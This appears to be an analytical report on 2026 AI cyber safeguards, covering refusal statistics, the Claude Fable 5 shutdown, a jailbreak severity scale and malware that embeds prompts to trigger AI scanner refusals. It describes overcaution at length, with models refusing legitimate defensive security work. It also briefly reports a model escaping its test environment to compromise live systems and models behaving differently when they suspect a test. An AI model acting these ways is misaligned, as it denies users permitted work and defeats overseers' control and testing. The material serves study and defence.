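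The testers may also have had less information. OpenAI says they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, but doesn't say whether they could read the monitor's reasoning, as the GPT-5.6 testers could. OpenAI's own staff had privileged access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing includes no work by the UK institute, which had broken the safeguards on both of the previous models it tested, so these results can't be compared directly with the institute's earlier ones.

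Without the classifiers, the smaller GPT-6 models also refuse far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though fewer than Astra. The table gives the share of attacks each model refused in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, with 95% confidence intervals for the cyber results.

| Model, without other safeguards | Cyber attacks refused | High-risk biology attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% (51.9–62.1) | 11.5% |
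| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 97.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) | 73.8% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is much too large to be due to chance, though the choice of attacks may explain part of it. Cyber was still the weakest of Astra's five categories, which also included severe biology requests and two levels of violence. Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models, refused more cyber attacks than Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

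GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same safeguards that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The UK testers repeatedly bypassed those safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, so how well the newer models resist attacks depends largely on their own refusals and on how widely OpenAI's fixes apply.

### A regression hidden by the classifiers

Better resistance to jailbreaks in one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both with the Critical cybersecurity rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company noticed that the models resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and calls the problem partly mitigated.

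GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in ordinary use. This is a reason to put more weight on tests of the separate classifiers, because those classifiers don't rely on the model's willingness to refuse.

The most detailed outside evidence on these models concerns biology. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes testing several versions of the same model, which OpenAI supplied with different safeguards. An early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused much more often.

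SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated version without classifiers refused every request in that test. The model went on sale on 17 November.

Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start. The classifiers had blocked what the model failed to refuse, as OpenAI intends when it trains the two separately. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have missed the model's failure, because it would have recorded perfect refusals both before and after the repair. Anyone who got past the classifiers would then have reached a model that seldom refused.

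## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Outside testers usually report a jailbreak to the developer, which fixes it and keeps offering the model. In June 2026, Amazon instead reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to the US government, and a day later Anthropic shut the model down for every customer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The debate that followed was mostly about how serious the jailbreak was, which the industry had no accepted way to measure.

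### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so keeping those abilities from attackers depended on its refusals, classifiers and monitoring.

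In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many more borderline requests, and sent most blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released the model then mainly because it had more confidence in the safeguards.

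Testing before the launch had mixed results. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*, outsiders in a bounty programme tested the model for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request this jailbreak worked on, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. Even a narrower jailbreak is more useful to an attacker if it works on an agent, because an agent can run its code and correct the mistakes.

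Anthropic expected the safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. If the interruptions were spread evenly, a programmer who started 20 sessions a week would be interrupted at most about once a week.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after the launch. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the classifiers had not been bypassed and that the model's answers contained only public information.

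### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

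Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

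The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. As written, the order would have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak while stopping a British hospital from using Fable 5 to repair its software. It also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

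### What each side argued

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

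The administration did not treat every jailbreak this way. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, the danger came from the model behind the safeguards. If researchers had found a gap within two days of the launch, officials could not know what else might get through it, and a short pause would have given everyone time to find out.

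The Executive Brief also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The grounds for the suspicion were unclear, so it adds little to the case.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. When it ran the examples from Amazon's report on less capable models, many of those models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

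The comparison Anthropic describes is strong evidence about the flaws Amazon reported but weaker evidence about the technique, because it covers only those flaws. Weaker models can match Fable 5 on easy flaws even if it is far better at finding hard ones. A more informative test would apply the same technique to vulnerabilities that weaker models miss and check whether the classifiers let the answers through.

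Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that defenders normally ask, which is what the model was meant to help with. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...". Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

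The ease of the bypass matters to both arguments. If an ordinary question was enough, the classifiers had probably been blocking work they should have allowed, and answering the question did little harm. But an attacker could ask the same question about a hospital's software, and a safeguard that fails so easily would offer little protection if the answer revealed a serious new flaw.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that Amazon's examples posed little added danger. The administration had a better case for a quick investigation than for an order affecting every foreign user. CNAS argues that the government should have a standing process for handling jailbreak reports, run by the US testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, and match the response to the risk. Possible responses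 include a patch, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off the public. With such a process, the government could have made the comparison with weaker models itself before deciding on an order.

### The return, with a stricter classifier

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

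Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic, working closely with the government, had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's 0% result on CyberGym, the 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations.

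Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no results or details of what CAISI tried or for how long. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its announcement. The judgement on the old safeguards is awkward for the government because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

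The new classifier also flags a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained about too many blocks before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic accepted more blocks on work it wants the model to do in order to stop a technique it considered close to harmless. This tradeoff is odd by Anthropic's own standards, because its list of cyber requests classes debugging as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The tradeoff makes more sense as a concession to get the model back on sale than as a security measure.

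### Safety margins and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic calls Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak, meaning that it worked only on requests the classifiers blocked out of caution. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each request is harmful. To make as few mistakes as possible, a developer might block every request above 50%. A developer that wanted a wide safety margin might block every request above 2%. It would then block a request to check a login page for flaws if the estimate was 5%, even though the request is 95% likely to be innocent.

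The margin also makes it harder to disguise a harmful request. In raw scores, 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to about 90% and −3.9 to about 2%. Suppose that a plain request for ransomware scores 2.2. To get the request through, a disguise has to lower the score by 2.2 if the limit is 0, but by 6.1 if the limit is −3.9.

| How far the disguise lowers the raw score | Most suspicious request that gets past a 2% limit |
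|---|---|
| 0 | 2% likely to be harmful |
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6.1 | 90% |

A disguise that lowers scores by 1 is a minor jailbreak, because nearly everything it lets through is harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak greatly lowers scores, but only for one behaviour, such as writing an exploit for one type of flaw. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak greatly lowers scores for a whole class of harmful requests.

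The margin helps most against disguises that only partly work. It does little against an attack split into innocent-looking pieces, because a margin wide enough to catch the pieces would also block much ordinary programming.

A wide margin also gives people more jailbreaks to find, because the classifier blocks harmless requests that they can then try to get past it. Each success can look like a failure of the safeguards. The number of reported jailbreaks may rise when a developer becomes more cautious, so the seriousness of a report is hard to judge until somebody has worked out what the jailbreak unlocks.

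### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers aren't expected to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they could do.

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors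 score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
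| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different kinds of skill. A technique might require expertise in language models and still produce exploits that would impress a professional hacker. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model reports fifty vulnerabilities and only three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker needs the expertise to pick out those three.

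If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get an initial level, which they can raise but never lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include the lack of a quick fix, greater danger when the jailbreak is combined with others, and a single output serious enough to need its own response. An unreliable technique could therefore get a high rating if it revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

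Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of logging software. When Log4Shell became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same output would provide no capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the rating falls to CJS-0.

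By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 if assessors scored only the outputs in its report, since weaker models produced the same results. If they scored the most dangerous output the technique could produce, they would first have to try it on harder targets. The draft defines capability gain by what "a single successful jailbreak" provides, which doesn't make clear which outputs to score. The scale alone would not have ended the dispute in June, but with it both sides would have known which test they needed.

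### Severity depends on everyone else's models

Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know how much danger the public faces. If a rival released a model as capable as Fable 5 with hardly any safeguards, attackers would be better off, but the measured severity of every Fable 5 jailbreak would fall because the rival's model would offer the same help.

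Safeguards differ widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the non-profit FAR.AI on 29 July, describes a test of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 per model, but those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 held. An attacker would therefore gain little capability by jailbreaking Fable 5 for any task that Grok or Gemini can do.

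This is also the best outside evidence on Fable 5 after its return. However, a model that passes one test may fail another, and GPT-5.6 failed when UK government testers attacked it before its launch.

### What the scale leaves out

CNAS proposed four axes for assessing jailbreaks on 26 June, before Anthropic's draft appeared. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent.

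Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth. The ease of weaponisation axis may cover part of it, because an attacker whose jailbreak fails after a few turns has to do more of the work. But depth deserves more weight in cybersecurity, because much of OpenAI's case for its safeguards depends on serious attacks taking many turns.

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where a model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Where the model runs matters when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent, but it matters less for malicious code, because a criminal who wants ransomware can jailbreak a model from an ordinary account and use the result anywhere.

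Resilient Cyber also notes that CVSS scores a flaw's theoretical severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting it. The newsletter cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Anthropic's axes don't measure whether criminals are already using a jailbreak either. Anthropic does mention active use in its response plan for the most severe cases, such as an ongoing attack on power grids or banks, when it would begin preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. But a jailbreak that criminals used daily for lesser crimes could still get the same score as one that existed only in a researcher's report.

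### Who does the scoring

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to rate them low, because a high rating may mean an expensive fix or a shutdown. The rule against lowering the initial level offers limited protection, since the developer still chooses the four scores that determine that level. Capability gain is especially open to dispute, because the score depends on which other models and tools the assessor tries.

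Researchers who report jailbreaks already face this problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These changes should get reports to the company faster, but Anthropic still decides how serious each one is.

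Resilient Cyber recommends giving the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that scoring project and so has a stake in the recommendation. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess how severe jailbreaks are. Neither sells the models, but in June the government acted before anyone had settled how severe a jailbreak was.

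Anthropic has become somewhat more open to outside scrutiny. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It may have had little choice about the early access. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime".

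By November, the idea of a common scale had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide scale would make it easier to compare jailbreaks across companies, but the conflict of interest would remain if the forum's members went on rating their own products.

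## What wrong refusals cost defenders

A severity scale rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, but the harm that blocks do to honest users is harder to rate. This is because much of the evidence is individual complaints, and the most detailed study of refusals in real security work tested models from 2024.

### Complaints about Fable 5

Security researchers began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its release in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, said that just asking for secure code could get a user moved to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported both complaints in the TechCrunch article *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, along with one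 from a researcher whose request for a code review was blocked.

Under Anthropic's list of cyber uses, blocking a request for secure code is a mistake. Blocking the code review is less clearly a mistake, because looking for flaws that other tools can find is in the low-risk category, where Anthropic blocks many requests on purpose.

The complaints continued after Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier. Antipov (2026) reported in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* that the model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. In November, a product engineer described a similar experience in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), without naming the Claude model. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work.

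The same engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploit code to use against the company's services, and Claude refused that too. Anthropic intends to block exploit development for unverified users, so only the first refusal was clearly a mistake. The engineer objected to verification because it meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

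These accounts show what kinds of work the safeguards block, but not how often, because people whose requests go through don't post complaints. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, and on a popular model, interrupting even 1% would produce many complaints.

### Refusal rates in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, measured how often three models refused defenders' requests. The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

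| Type of work | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, told the student to consult a professional, or gave only generic advice, so some of the "refusals" may have been of some use. The highest rates in the table, for hardening and malware analysis, probably come from a small share of the requests. The researchers' predictions of refusals from the type of work alone were little better than guessing, and they would probably have been more accurate if those two categories had made up much of the data.

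The models in the study seem to have refused requests whose meaning was close to something harmful. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest, which looks like the crude reaction to vocabulary that Suiche suspected in Fable 5. But a list of such words, combined with whether the student mentioned authorisation, predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Refusals based on meaning are harder to fix than a keyword filter, because a defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart is asking about the same thing as its author.

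Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by saying that the student was on the defending team), compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the refused requests and tried again, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because models vary in their answers and retrying only the refused requests can only lower the count. The refusal rate was 50% for requests with both a security term and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

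Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. Such claims are unreliable, since the espionage group of 2025 also made them, but treating them as evidence of malicious intent is harder to justify.

An autonomous agent may not be able to reword a refused request or do the work by hand, as a student can. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job was done. An agent that had to respond to an incident, analyse the malware and then harden the system would complete all three steps only 30% of the time if each step failed independently at the rate in the table. Current models may do much better or worse. The study is evidence that wrong refusals were common in 2024, and its method could be used to measure them now.

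### A refusal during an incident

How much a single refusal harms defenders depends on when it comes. David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, uses "safety penalty" to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. The main example in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the company's live systems. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test.

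When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which did the analysis. Bianco says the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. Hugging Face also had an advantage few victims would have, because running open models is its business. Verified access would be little help to a company that hadn't already applied, since it would have to wait days for approval during a break-in.

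This is one incident, and Bianco gives no figure for how often refusals hold up investigations. Security teams would produce that figure if they followed the article's advice to track how often their models refuse. Bianco also recommends keeping a fallback ready or using a model that won't refuse. A team that recorded the type of task and the time lost could send the developer more useful evidence than an anecdote.

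### Malware that tries to trigger a refusal

When a model's job is to inspect files, a refusal can leave malware unexamined, and attackers have noticed this. Developers treat refusal as the safe choice because it keeps a model from writing malware.

In August 2026, the security company ESET reported a malicious script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy companies. The group had added a comment, a note in the code that has no effect when the script runs, containing a request for dangerous help unrelated to the script. According to Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI system to react to the request and stop analysing the rest of the script. The script's purpose was to install other malware used only by this group.

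The technique, which ESET named GuardBreaker, appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, an article on ESET's news site, says the comment suggests that the group expected to meet an AI scanner. The comment's presence doesn't show that any scanner stopped. The article also describes malicious software packages with related tricks, including false instructions to the scanner and filler meant to use up the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

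All of these are forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where a model will read it as part of its task. They work because a language model receives its instructions and the file it is inspecting as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A model that refuses the planted request has followed its training correctly, but it has responded to the attacker instead of the security analyst, who asked only for an inspection of the file.

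Better refusal training wouldn't solve this, and a more sensitive classifier could make it worse by giving attackers more ways to trigger a refusal. The damage depends mainly on how the software around the model handles the refusal. If it records "nothing found", the malware gets through. If it marks the file as unexamined and holds it for another check, the attacker has drawn attention to the file.

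Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, recommends backing up AI analysis with other methods, such as checking a file's reputation and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. A sandbox records what the script does, so comments in the code don't affect its results. Janosik adds that some of these older methods may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

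### What a refusal can reveal about code

A refusal can also give a defender useful information. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described an approach it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. According to CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, safeguards meant to keep a model from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can act on. A safeguard may stop an ordinary code review because the model had found a serious flaw and was about to explain it.

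A blocked review is a stronger sign that a file contains a serious flaw when the safeguard rarely blocks harmless reviews. Suppose a company has a model review 1,000 files, 10 of which contain a serious flaw, and the safeguard blocks the review of 6 flawed files and 50 sound ones. About 11% of the blocked files are flawed, compared with 1% of all the files. If the developer cuts the mistaken blocks from 50 to 20, the rate rises to 23%. A safeguard that blocks nearly every code review, as some users said Fable 5 did, would reveal almost nothing about which files are flawed.

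A security team can log which file the model was reviewing when each block occurred and have a person look at those files first. A static analyser or a model with verified access can check them too. The reviewer should look for planted text as well as flaws, since either could have caused the block. Files that the model reviews without interruption still need their usual checks, because 4 of the 10 flawed files in this example caused no block.

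Attackers who have the same code, as with open-source software, can also see when a model refuses to discuss it. The refusal may reveal that the code has a flaw, even without giving the details, so the owner has good reason to investigate quickly.

### How the developers adjusted

OpenAI moved towards more blocking in July 2026 and reported a roughly tenfold rise for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise could have come from stopping ten times as many attackers or from stopping many more legitimate programmers, who could then retry on a weaker model.

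In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat service, Claude Code and its workplace product Cowork. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, the figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The report gives only the relative change, so Fable 5.2 might still interrupt a security researcher many times a day.

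Cyber requests that Fable 5.2 blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which is probably worse at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable 5.2's underlying model, on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%, about 150 fewer. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5, so the gap is probably larger for defenders whose requests fall back to it.

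### Testing whether the safeguards are as strong

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but we can't tell from the fall in blocks whether that is true. Suppose that Fable 5.1 blocked 100 cyber requests, 10 of them harmful, and that Fable 5.2 blocks 40 from the same traffic. If all 10 harmful requests are among the 40, Anthropic has removed only mistaken blocks. But if Anthropic just loosened the classifier, Fable 5.2 could still block 40 requests while letting some of the harmful ones through.

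One way to find out is to run the same traffic through both versions and have experts examine requests that only the older one blocked. They would need a large sample. If they checked 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be fairly confident that the harmful share was below 1%. But if the new version let through 60,000 requests that the old one blocked, 1% would be 600 harmful requests, possibly most of the harmful ones in the traffic.

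A test set with many known harmful cases would measure recall more efficiently. OpenAI's biology results are an example of a useful comparison because they cover both harmless and harmful requests, so readers can judge the trade-off for themselves. In OpenAI's own tests, run without the external monitors, the share of harmless requests that the model answered without over-refusing rose from 91.7% with GPT-5.5 to 98.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, which OpenAI called a slight regression.

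Fixed test sets don't adapt, so testing the claim also requires attackers who do. The fairest test would give the same outside team equal time and access to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, then compare how long the team took to find a jailbreak for each and how much of the model's skill remained after it. Because a team would learn from the first version it attacked, two teams could start with different versions and then swap.

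A developer that puts a familiar safeguard on a new model has to measure its wrong refusals again. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports how often several defences made models refuse safe prompts, and the same defence could behave very differently from one model to another. One defence led a Gemma model to refuse outright more than half of a set of safe prompts that look dangerous. The exact rates are open to question because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and it had often mistaken compliance for refusal in the MalwareBench tests. The prompts were also general, not about security.

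### Who gains from wide blocking

Suiche complained about Fable 5 but thought Anthropic was right to start with strict safeguards. He told TechCrunch that it is better to catch too many people at release than too few, and to relax the safeguards over time. Starting strict is safer because a developer can loosen a classifier a week later but can't take back an exploit.

The extra time from blocking should favour defenders as long as models remain better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but OpenAI warns that this advantage may shrink. How long that time lasts depends on how soon open models catch up, which the UK AI Security Institute estimates takes four to eight months.

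Critics reply that attackers don't have to wait. Bianco points out that attackers can already use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions. About 100 security leaders made a similar argument in June, when they asked the US government to lift its order against Fable 5. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that they said the ban disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2 filled the gap. Their letter was about losing the whole model, which is much worse than having some requests blocked.

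Defenders can use open models too, which weakens this argument. If those models are nearly as good as the closed ones, as Bianco suggests, blocking does little to hinder attackers or defenders who switch. If closed models are far ahead, blocking hinders both more, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself favour either side.

Attackers have an advantage in timing because they can choose a model weeks in advance, while a defender may discover a refusal in the middle of a break-in. Defenders also have to follow their employers' rules about which models they may use and where data can go. Some have already prepared for refusals. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to build products on several models and to host open ones themselves. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes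 researchers leaving American models for open alternatives, some of them Chinese. A security company can afford to run a second model more easily than a small hospital can.

The case for delaying attackers also depends on defenders being able to use the delay. If a block stops an attacker from exploiting a flaw but also stops the owner from fixing it, the flaw will still be there when a less restricted model becomes as capable. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining Anthropic's verification programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This gives defenders the stronger model for a specific job without giving them unrestricted access to it. An engineer without an enterprise plan still has to apply for verification or put up with the blocks.
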